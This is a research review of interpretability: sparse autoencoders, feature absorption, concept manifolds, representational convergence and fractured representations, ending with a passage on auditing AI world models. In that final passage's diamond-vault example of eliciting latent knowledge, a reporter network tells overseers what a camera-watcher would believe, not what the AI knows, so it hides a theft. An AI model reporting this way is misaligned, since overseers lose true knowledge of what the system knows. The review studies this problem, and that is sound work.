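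Prediction sometimes reduced success too. When the researchers added Alignment to $\pi_{0.5}$, success in RoboTwin's plain scenes fell from 69.1% to 63.6%, and weaker versions of the training goal still reduced it. They suspect that the new goal disturbed what $\pi_{0.5}$ had already learned. The future expert and external predictor, which do not change its visual activations, raised success by 2 to 3 percentage points. With a quarter of the usual LIBERO data, Queries reduced success from 84.9% to 70.1%.

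The choice of what to predict also mattered. Predicting descriptions from DINOv3 and SigLIP, which capture what is in an image, helped all four designs. Predicting a compressed form of the video itself made two of them perform worse on LIBERO-Plus than they did without prediction. This result fits Wang's doubts about video generators, although DreamZero shows that detailed video can still be useful.

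### One model or two

Prediction and action can share a network, as they do in DreamZero, but engineers still disagree about whether they should. Five researchers debated the question at a workshop of the 2026 RSS robotics conference, as 张 (2026) reports in *顶会具身辩论赛实况*.

Laura Smith of Physical Intelligence, the company behind $\pi_{0.5}$, argued for using one model both to understand the world and to act in it, since language models already combine many specialised parts in a single network. Max Li of NVIDIA agreed about the long run, but said that for now there is a wide gap between what these models can predict and what robots can do.

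Li Chen of the research group OpenDriveLab replied that a robot has to respond quickly, and that a large world model in the same network would slow it down. Danfei Xu, of Georgia Tech and NVIDIA, added that separate models are easier to fix, because engineers can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the policy acted badly on a good prediction. The audience narrowly favoured keeping the models separate.

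Chen's argument is weaker if policies can avoid generating video, as Fast-WAM and iWAM do. Xu's argument depends on being able to inspect the prediction, so it applies better to DreamZero's videos than to iWAM's activations, although DreamZero is a single model.

Sherry Yang, of Google and New York University, gave a different reason. A world model needs training data with many failures, such as collisions and dropped objects, to learn physics, while a policy should mostly learn from success. Training one network on both could teach the robot bad habits. The comparisons by Ma and colleagues do not test this, because their predictors were trained on demonstrations, together with the policies that used them. The comparisons show that a dedicated component can help, but not that it would do better with its own training data.

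These results don't show that a robot needs a separate predictor, because $\pi_{0.5}$ has none and folded towels better than any of Yuan and colleagues' policies.

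## Splitting activations into discrete concepts

A probe can find only what a researcher thinks to look for, as the switch from probing for colours to probing for ownership in Othello-GPT showed. Nobody could list the right labels for everything a large language model knows, so researchers have looked for ways to split activations into concepts without labels. If these methods succeeded completely, they would show that a network's knowledge consists of separable parts that people can understand.

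Most attempts start from the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents each concept as a feature, a direction in activation space. The activations $x$ for a piece of text are then a sum of directions $d_i$, each multiplied by the strength $z_i$ of that concept in the text:

$$x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \cdots + z_M d_M$$

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon. Features for tennis, England and each player would be active, and nearly all others would be zero.

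A network presumably represents many more concepts than it has dimensions. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, has 4,096 activations at each layer for each word, so at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in more concepts by representing them with directions that overlap.

For example, a network might have only two activations for three features and space their directions 120 degrees apart. If the first feature has strength 1 and the others are off, measuring the activations along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero then recovers the correct strengths. If the first two features both have strength 1 and the third is off, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its true strength.

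This interference occurs only when overlapping features are active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore measure it by multiplying the overlap of two directions by the average product of their strengths:

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

Two features that never occur in the same text can overlap heavily without interfering with each other. Since most texts involve only a few of all possible concepts, a network could represent a great many this way.

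### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list of strengths $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction of length one, and together these columns form the dictionary. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

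$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input.

Training uses no labels, so someone must then work out what each feature stands for, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In 2024 Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model brought the bridge into its answers.

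Results like this encouraged a more ambitious hope that, if researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to check the list for dangerous ones, or even establish that the model would never lie.

### Three claims about features

Lewis Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, argued in his 2024 essay on the strong feature hypothesis that this hope depends on more than the evidence supports. He separated three claims:

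- The *weak linear hypothesis* is that networks represent some concepts as directions.
- The *strong linear hypothesis* is that everything a network computes with is a direction of this kind.
- *Monosemanticity* is the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation.

Smith considers the weak linear hypothesis well supported, and the successful edits to Othello-GPT are good evidence for it. But more examples of the same kind would not establish the strong version, because a network could represent many things as directions and represent the rest in some other way.

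A direction can be monosemantic and still be hard to interpret. Computer programs often contain a counter that records how many times they have repeated a step. A network might devote a direction to such a counter, but nobody could guess the direction's meaning from the texts that activate it, because the counter corresponds to nothing in the text. A network could also hold an understandable concept in a more complicated form than a direction.

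The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong linear hypothesis with monosemanticity. If it is true, a large enough catalogue of labelled features describes everything the network does.

### The case against a complete catalogue

Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. "Dog" might be one concept or a compound of many breeds, and a larger dictionary can always divide it further. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every training example, which would record the data without explaining it.

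His example of how this goes wrong is a network that represents coloured shapes using six features, one for each of three colours (red, blue and green) and three shapes (circle, triangle and square). A larger dictionary might instead contain nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape.

The usual penalty, which grows with total feature strength, favors the nine combined features. Suppose "red" and "triangle" are at right angles and both have strength 1. Describing a red triangle with these two features takes a total strength of 2. A single "red triangle" feature, pointing halfway between them, rebuilds the same activations with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The nine-feature dictionary therefore scores better, but it has no separate feature for the color that a red triangle and a red square share. If the training data contained no green squares, a dictionary of the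 other eight combinations could not describe one, but the six separate color and shape features still could.

The meaning of a feature also depends on how the network uses it. Smith studied how small language models handle relative clauses and found features that signaled to the rest of the network whether a noun was singular or plural. These features seemed narrower in the texts that activated them most strongly, so a label based on those texts would have missed their role.

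Smith's argument against the strong linear hypothesis comes from Dennett. To choose a legal chess move, a player might consult a mental picture of the board, but would then have to find a legal move on that picture, which is much the same problem. If using one representation always required another, the process would never end. At some point the system must simply act in a certain way, and the rule it follows can be tacit.

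Dennett's chess program, which "wants" its queen out early, is a case of this. The habit could come from the order in which the program considers its pieces. Cummins describes another possible source, which is poor tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents respond in ways that leave the program's knights exposed, and only a queen move can protect them. In that case, the habit depends partly on how opponents play. An investigator who recorded every number in the program during a game would find positions and scores, but nothing that stood for bringing the queen out early.

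This argument works well against the idea that a feature by itself can explain understanding, since finding a feature for Arabic text doesn't explain how the network recognises Arabic. The argument works less well against the view that features are a network's variables and the weights between them do the computing.

A dictionary of the Sokoban network's activations could list the planned routes but would leave out the rule for where a pushed box ends up, because that rule is in the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues could still identify those weights, so knowledge that is missing from the features can still have its own separable part of the network.

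In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he had been too cautious and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He now thought the endless regress had probably always ruled out any version of the hypothesis that included monosemanticity. He thought it was easier to defend the idea that networks mainly manipulate directions, whether or not people can understand them, but he remained sceptical of it. He still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful approximations for exploring a network.

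### Different runs, different dictionaries

If a network has one true set of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same eight billion words and word fragments in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

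The features of a dictionary have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs them to maximize average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it was paired with the same feature both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, meaning the directions were within about 45 degrees of each other. This is a fairly generous standard, since two random directions in such a large space are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

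Two dictionaries trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,072 features shared 30%. The researchers then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, and on average about 35% of the features in each of the nine appeared in none of the others.

Some of the features that failed to match were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted which texts would activate it with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A single dictionary therefore leaves out many concepts that another would include.

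The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Longer training increased the overlap, and dictionaries trained with the penalty on total strength agreed more than TopK dictionaries. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement with smaller dictionaries trained using this penalty. Agreement can be misleading. One study reported good matches between features in neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2, but Google DeepMind had started all those dictionaries from the same random seed.

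Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing activation space, but does not list the features the network really uses. Their results don't quite rule out such a list, because each dictionary might contain a different sample from a much longer set of true features, and the most frequently active features did tend to appear in all nine dictionaries.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show why even perfect data may not determine which concepts underlie a network's activations. Suppose a network has just two states, $u$ and $v$, which occur equally often. One explanation is that concepts $a$ and $b$ are equally common, with $a$ always producing $u$ and $b$ always producing $v$. Another is that $a$ is present three-quarters of the time and produces $u$ in two-thirds of those cases and $v$ in the others, while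 $b$ is present the rest of the time and always produces $v$. Both explanations fit the data exactly, but when the state is $v$, the concept is certainly $b$ under the first and equally likely to be $a$ or $b$ under the second. Choosing between them requires further assumptions about the concepts, and different sparse autoencoders build in different assumptions.

### A feature that misses "short"

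Some features seem to represent a clear concept but fail to activate on some examples of it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, examined a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B in which one feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. But it did not activate on the word "short", and a separate feature for "short" activated instead.

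The network still encoded the letter. The "short" feature pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did, but it was about five times as strong on that word, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's ability to give the first letter of "short". Switching off only the part of the feature that did not point in the "starts with S" direction made little difference. The researchers call this absorption, because the narrow feature has absorbed part of the broad one.

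They reproduced the effect with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly. When the second could occur only together with the first, the autoencoder's version of the first switched off whenever the second was present. As with the coloured shapes, this happened because the training penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two. Absorption appeared in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. A feature that seemed to track deception could likewise stay off in some cases of deception.

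Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives this from the training goal alone. Take two features $d$ and $j$ that are each off for some inputs, with an angle $\theta$ between them, and let $m_j$ be the average strength of $j$ over all inputs. For such a pair, the conditions that the best dictionaries must meet imply that

$$\min_{z_d=0}\frac{z_j}{m_j} \;\le\; 1-\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{z_d=0}\frac{z_j}{m_j}$$

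where both limits cover only the inputs on which $d$ is off. Let $d$ be "dog" and $j$ be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so both limits are zero and $\cos\theta$ must be 1. The two features would have to point in the same direction, so a good dictionary cannot keep them as separate features. For a feature unrelated to dogs that is active at full strength on 5% of inputs, the limits are 0 and 20, which allows any angle.

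The dictionary can replace a "dog" feature with a feature for each breed, which researchers call feature splitting, or it can switch the "dog" feature off for labradors, which they call absorption. In either case, the absence of a complete "dog" feature is not evidence about whether the network has the concept.

Dorrell tested the condition on a dictionary for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on text that resembled the training data. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The theory also confirms Smith's worry about size. Under the usual penalty, one feature aimed directly at an input always incurs a smaller penalty than two that combine to describe it. A wide enough dictionary can therefore do no better than to give each training example its own feature, with examples that lie in the same direction sharing one. So making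 the dictionary larger need not bring it closer to a natural list of concepts.

### Days on a circle

Even an ideal dictionary would have trouble with concepts that are not directions in the first place. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In an idealised version, a day that comes $k$ days after Monday has the position

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

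This puts Sunday next to Monday and makes counting days forward a rotation. But neither coordinate means much on its own. For example, the first is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts lie on curved surfaces like this, which they call manifolds. They found such arrangements for days, colours, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved the model's activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly, which shows that the model uses the arrangement.

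A dictionary of features can describe a curved surface in two simple ways. In *capture*, a small fixed group of features spans the space that contains the surface, and their activation strengths give the position on the surface. In *tiling*, each feature covers one patch. Bhalla and colleagues examined five types of sparse autoencoder and found a mixture, with many partly redundant features for each surface. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

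This could explain why steering (changing a model's behaviour by amplifying a feature) often works poorly. On AxBench, a 2025 Stanford benchmark, asking for a concept in the prompt worked better than amplifying autoencoder features, although Dana Arad and colleagues later got good results by choosing the features more carefully. If a model's activations are at Wednesday and someone adds a "Thursday" feature of the same length, the result points halfway between the two days and lies 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day. Adding more of the Thursday feature brings the direction closer to Thursday but moves the activations even further from the circle. Steering along the circle would also require removing some of Wednesday.

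Curved surfaces could also explain the instability between runs. A smooth surface has no natural boundaries between patches, so one dictionary might have a feature for 1980 to 1985 and another for 1983 to 1988, and both would describe the years equally well. This explanation is plausible for years or temperatures, but less so for abbreviated country names in court citations. A direct test would check whether the features that differ between runs mostly lie on curved surfaces.

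Bhalla and colleagues also tried to reassemble the surfaces by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They regard the method as a workaround, because features that serve several concepts blur the groups.

### A test for atomic features

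Peng and colleagues defend the older view that activations are sums of a few directions from a fixed set. They call these directions atomic features and work out what dictionaries should look like if the view is correct.

Suppose there are $M$ atomic features and each input can be described with at most $K$ of them. If every combination of $K$ features occurs, with enough variation in their strengths, then no dictionary can describe every input exactly using fewer than $K$ features. An exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ features in total must use at least $2K$ of them for some input. For example, a person who always saw a tree beside a pavement might invent one word for the pair, but would then need an awkward phrase for a tree alone.

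This theorem doesn't apply to Smith's coloured shapes because they don't vary enough. No shape is both red and blue, and no triangle is only faintly red. If redness varied independently of shape, a single "red triangle" feature could not describe a pale red triangle, and the six parts would again have the advantage. So whether a real network has atomic features in this sense depends partly on how freely its concepts combine.

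A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atomic feature. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature $i$ is active, and number the features from most to least common. With a suitable limit on how many features each input may use, a dictionary of size $m$ will contain feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. The most common features should therefore appear in every dictionary, and larger dictionaries should add rarer ones.

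Peng and colleagues tested three predictions with TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They trained the dictionaries on two models that turn texts into vectors, one from Google and one from NVIDIA. They again required a similarity of 0.7 for a match.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Features of a small dictionary recur in all larger ones | About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in each of the five larger sizes |
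| Dictionaries trained on different texts share features | 26% to 59% matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method |
| Large dictionaries contain both broad and narrow concepts | Average recovery of letter prefixes, places and species was best at the two largest sizes |

Some broad features disappeared and came back as the dictionary grew. For example, a feature for words starting with "a" became less accurate, then improved again at the largest sizes. This drop in accuracy went away when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features per input as the largest, so their limit had probably been too strict. This also explains how broad and narrow features can coexist despite Dorrell's result, which assumes a penalty on the total strength of the features. TopK limits the number of active features instead, and merging two features helps less once that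 limit is high enough.

Larger dictionaries also separated some meanings that smaller ones had mixed. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers films. The dictionary of 131,072 had mostly separate features for these.

This is good evidence that the variation between dictionaries has some order, and it is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that common features are the most stable. But 70% of 4,096 is only about 2,900 features, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary, so the result provides little evidence about rare concepts. A curved surface could also produce stable features if the data cluster at a few points on it. For example, dictionaries of many sizes might all have a feature for each day of the week, even though the model arranges the days in a circle.

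### What would count against discreteness

The claim that every concept is a single direction is false. The days of the week are a counterexample because they lie on a circle in activation space, and moving along it changes a model's answers in the expected way. Concepts could still be discrete, since the days occupy their own small, identifiable region of that space. Defenders can widen the definition of "feature" to include planes and curved surfaces, but each widening makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

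We would have evidence against discreteness itself if a mechanism clearly did something in a trained network but no small group of directions, surfaces or weights accounted for it. Failing to find a feature is not enough, since the tools caused the failures with Othello and the word "short". A convincing demonstration would probably need a network whose workings researchers already know. For example, they could build an agent that pursues a goal only through many small habits, and show that changing any few of those habits doesn't change the goal.

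None of these studies contains such a case in a language model. The closest example is the networks in the first section that split a single regularity among disconnected pieces, but it is not yet known how often ordinary training produces this.

The theory of atomic features is easier to test. If a finite set of true features exists, dictionaries trained from different random seeds should begin to agree once they are large enough and use a suitable number of features per input. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less, and Smith wrote that he knew of no sign that this trend reverses, even in toy models. Peng and colleagues' results conflict with this, but they studied models that only encode text, whereas Paulo and Belrose studied models that generate it. Training several very large dictionaries from different seeds on a single text-generating model, with the limit on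 active features chosen as Peng and colleagues recommend, would test the two findings against each other directly.

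## Comparing the representations that different networks learn

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can find different features, but that may be a flaw in the autoencoders. Another way to look for natural concepts is to compare networks that different people trained on different data. If the structure of the world makes some concepts more natural than others, these networks should learn similar concepts, and a concept found in one would probably appear in the others.

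### Small summaries of a large world

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives a reason to expect different networks to learn similar representations. A litre of water in a kettle contains about $3 \times 10^{25}$ molecules, each with its own position and speed. Someone across the kitchen who wants tea needs to know little more than how much water there is and how hot it is, because collisions scramble the rest of the information. Wentworth claims that most of the world is like this, in that the information about a system that is relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Anything that learns to predict at a distance needs this summary and little else, so very different learners should find it.

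According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, these summaries are also the high-level concepts people already use. This is a separate and riskier claim, since a network might depend on summaries that people have never needed. In a comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, a reader objected that even people form different abstractions across languages, cultures and academic fields, although their brains are nearly identical, and gave the colour blue as one example.

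Colour suggests that different words need not mean a different underlying structure. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) arranged colours by how often they occur close together in photographs, and separately by how language models represent their names. Both arrangements roughly matched the one that people perceive. Two languages can put the border between blue and green in different places on the same arrangement.

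### Neighbours in pictures and captions

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. They also expect larger networks to be better at finding the best representation and more biased towards simple ones.

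They prove a version of this for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. The best such network gives observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ representations whose dot product is

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. If forks turn up near knives eight times as often as they turn up in general, the dot product for that pair is $\log 8$, or about 2.1, plus the constant. The ratio is a fact about kitchens, so a network that sees photographs and one that reads captions would learn the same number. But the proof requires every event to have exactly one photograph and one caption, with no information lost in either. Real captions leave out most of the picture, and no picture conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

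To compare real networks, Huh and colleagues gave images to vision networks and the images' captions to language models. They then checked whether both kinds of network placed the same items close together. If $S_i$ is the set of the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in one network, and $T_i$ is the same set in the other, the score is the average over all items of

$$\frac{|S_i \cap T_i|}{k}$$

For example, suppose there are five objects and $k$ is 2. The vision network's representations might depend mostly on the objects' shape and colour, and the language model's on what the objects are for.

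| Item | Nearest two, vision network | Nearest two, language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange | basketball, lemon | lemon, banana | 1 |
| lemon | tennis ball, banana | orange, banana | 1 |
| banana | lemon, tennis ball | orange, lemon | 1 |
| basketball | orange, tennis ball | tennis ball, orange | 2 |
| tennis ball | lemon, basketball | basketball, orange | 1 |

The networks share six of ten neighbours, so the score is 0.6, which is only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. Each item has four possible neighbours, so two pairs chosen at random would share one neighbour on average.

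Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, which makes the score expected by chance about 0.01. The highest score was 0.16, so even the best-matched networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. More impressively, the better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision networks. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

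### What the score leaves out

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more similar. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With two 12-layer networks, there are 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and with two 48-layer networks there are 2,304. Measures that compare the whole geometry at once also give higher scores by chance when layers have more activations.

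Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and then repeat the whole procedure many times, including the choice of the best layers. If 95% of the shuffled scores fall below $\tau$, the corrected score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

With a raw score $s$ of 0.40 and a $\tau$ of 0.25, for instance, only 0.20 is left.

After this correction, most of the trend disappeared from the measures of overall geometry. For one popular measure, the correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85, so size does not explain Huh and colleagues' trend. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more similar in which items they place close together, but not in how close they place them.

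That is less than the idealised proof predicts. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the proof implies the distances should match too, which the neighbour score does not measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also criticises the usual contrast between local and global measures, because they differ both in how much of the space they cover and in what they compare. This makes it hard to tell which difference matters.

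Using only 1,024 items causes a bigger problem. If a collection contains few vehicles, the same ones will be a car's nearest neighbours in both networks because the collection has nothing closer. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour can be another car in the same pose for the vision network, but a caption about the same model of car for the language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that enlarging the collection to 15 million items reduced the score for one pair of networks from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models fell much less.

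When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, the score was stable as the collection grew, so the drop doesn't mean that the original agreement was false. Vision and language networks agree about broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The trend for more capable language models to agree more with vision networks also didn't clearly continue. Recent language models agreed less than expected from the older results when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the trend partly held when ability was measured by text prediction.

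This counts against Huh and colleagues' hypothesis more than Wentworth's. Under Wentworth's, different learners should share a concept like "car", but a summary would drop details like the pose of one car. Language models' representations also match each other in fine detail. Across six models, the distances between captions of images in the same category had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

But none of this shows that the world itself causes the convergence. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and people choose what to photograph and how to describe it, so the networks may converge because they learn the same human habits of description. Robots that learn from their own actions would provide a more independent test. Huh and colleagues noted in 2024 that robotics had no standard way to represent the state of the world, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis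 on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored among models that predict the effects of actions.

### One skull, two networks

Networks that represent the same things as similar may still compute their answers differently. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley looked for such differences in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The finished picture is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour, and any neuron's activity across all the pixels can be displayed as a picture too.

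Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures and chose which ones to breed. The site then mutated and recombined the networks that generated those pictures, without setting a target. In the ancestry of one picture, a skull, left-right symmetry appeared first, then something like a face, and the skull only later. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network of equivalent architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the finished skull, and the two pictures look the same.

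The neurons in the two networks form different patterns. In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appear in the early layers, and later layers build on them. In the trained network, the patterns are irregular patches for 12 layers, and the two sides match only at the output.

Changing single weights shows why this matters. Suppose the brightness of a picture should equal the distance from its centre line, $|x|$. One network might compute $w|x|$ with $w = 1$, and another

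$$a\max(x,0) + b\max(-x,0)$$

with $a = b = 1$. They agree at every point. If $w$ rises to 1.5, both sides get brighter and the picture stays symmetric. If $a$ rises to 1.5, only the right side does. In the second network, symmetry is just a coincidence between two numbers.

Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time in both skull networks. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and the result was usually still a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight produced meaningless distortion. Moving many weights at once in random directions gave the same contrast, so the difference doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

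They call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation because separate parts of it do the same job, and jobs that should be independent interfere with one another. In this report's terms, the trained network's symmetry is tacit.

The hypothesis that ordinary training tends to produce such structure goes well beyond this evidence. The networks are tiny, the detailed comparisons cover three pictures, and the evolved networks were selected over many rounds by people who like symmetry. Training on a single skull also puts little pressure on a network to represent symmetry as a rule. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls to see whether the pieces of the representation unify.

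Later work suggests that gradient descent need not produce fractured representations. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, turned the weight test into a score, the share of weights that can change while a vision-language model still recognises the object. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero. Networks with near-duplicate neurons removed scored above zero on all three pictures, and scored highest at a particular depth. The score is rough because a weight that barely affects the picture also passes the test.

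*Are UFOs Real?* offers evidence that the form of a network's internal representations affects its learning. The method trains a second, smaller network to compress the main network's activity, and penalises the main network for whatever the second cannot reconstruct. A transformer trained on division modulo 97 with a standard penalty on large weights took a median of 98,000 training steps to solve problems it had not seen. Adding the best version of the new penalty reduced the median to 8,000. Some of the benefit may come from forcing activity into fewer dimensions, because a version whose second network had fixed random weights still reduced the median to 33,000.

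### Looking for fracture in large models

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is mostly uneven behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. In spring 2025, GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. These are small, informal tests of old models, and unfamiliar pictures may be hard for other reasons.

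GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the birds. Kumar and colleagues reply that wider training could have hidden the fracture without repairing it, as the perfect skull shows. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test by behaviour, because errors support it and correct answers don't count against it.

Evidence from inside language models is more useful. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that several circuits (sets of connected components) can each account for the same ability while sharing few parts. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), what people would call one concept often appears as a family of features, and when researchers disable one circuit, another may compensate. However, the orderly circle that language models form for the days of the week does not resemble the inside of the trained skull.

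Addition would be fractured in a model that used one mechanism to add pencils and another to add chickens. Having several circuits for addition isn't enough to show fracture, because a spare circuit that works for every kind of object is a backup. Researchers could test for fracture by disabling the components a model needs for adding pencils and checking whether it can still add chickens.

High similarity scores can't rule out fracture either. Researchers usually report the best-matching layers, and the two skull networks would get a nearly perfect neighbour score at their last layer because they have the same output. Wentworth's argument also leaves fracture possible, because it gives a reason for different learners to find the same summary but not for each to store it in one place.

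More behavioural tests would not distinguish the skull networks, because the picture already shows everything each network does. The recovery procedure of Richens and colleagues has the same limitation, since it uses only an agent's choices. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent under observation but different under intervention. The difference matters to anyone editing a network or training it further, and to an auditor who hopes to reuse concepts found in an earlier model. The auditor would have to repeat the interventions on the new model even if it gave the same answers.

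## What an audit can read from a model

One hopeful argument in AI alignment is that people could make an advanced AI safe by learning to read and edit its world model, even if its plans and goals stayed hidden. Most of what people want from an AI concerns the world, such as a patient's recovery, but training usually rewards something easier to measure, such as the readings on the patient's monitor. If engineers could find how the AI's world model represents the patient's health, they could build a new agent whose goal referred to the patient's health instead of the readings.

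Supporters also expect a capable agent's model to be readable. A planner may need any fact at any moment, so the agent should keep its facts together where the planner can reach them. Other parts of the agent would use the same store, and the agent would have to update it while running, so everything in it should follow a consistent format. Anyone who worked out the format could then read the whole store. There is no similar reason to expect order among an agent's habits and goals.

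An AI's world model can help an auditor only if the AI keeps it in a separate component, with a consistent format and concepts that people share. The evidence that AIs meet these conditions is partial. The theorems show that a capable agent's choices contain accurate information about its world, but not that the agent stores this information in one place. The Sokoban network's path channels have a consistent format, but its designers had given it a memory laid out like the board. Language models seem less orderly. After researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower accordingly but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Different networks also match more closely on broad categories than on fine detail.

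Even with a complete account of what an AI knows, an auditor could not predict what it will do, because that also depends on its goals. A locksmith and a burglar can have the same model of a lock and use it for different purposes. Supporters can reply that they would choose the new agent's goals themselves, but an auditor has to judge the AI that already exists.

### When people grade the answers

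An auditor also needs a way to extract the model's knowledge. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI might work out that a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People could train a reporter, a second network that takes the AI's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

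During training, people grade the reporter's answers using only what the camera shows, so at least two kinds of reporter would get good grades. One translates the AI's knowledge into words, and the other works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that.

| What happened | Camera image | Answer from the translator | Answer from the predictor of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
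| Nothing | diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief took the diamond | empty stand | no | no |
| A thief took it and left a picture | diamond | no | yes |

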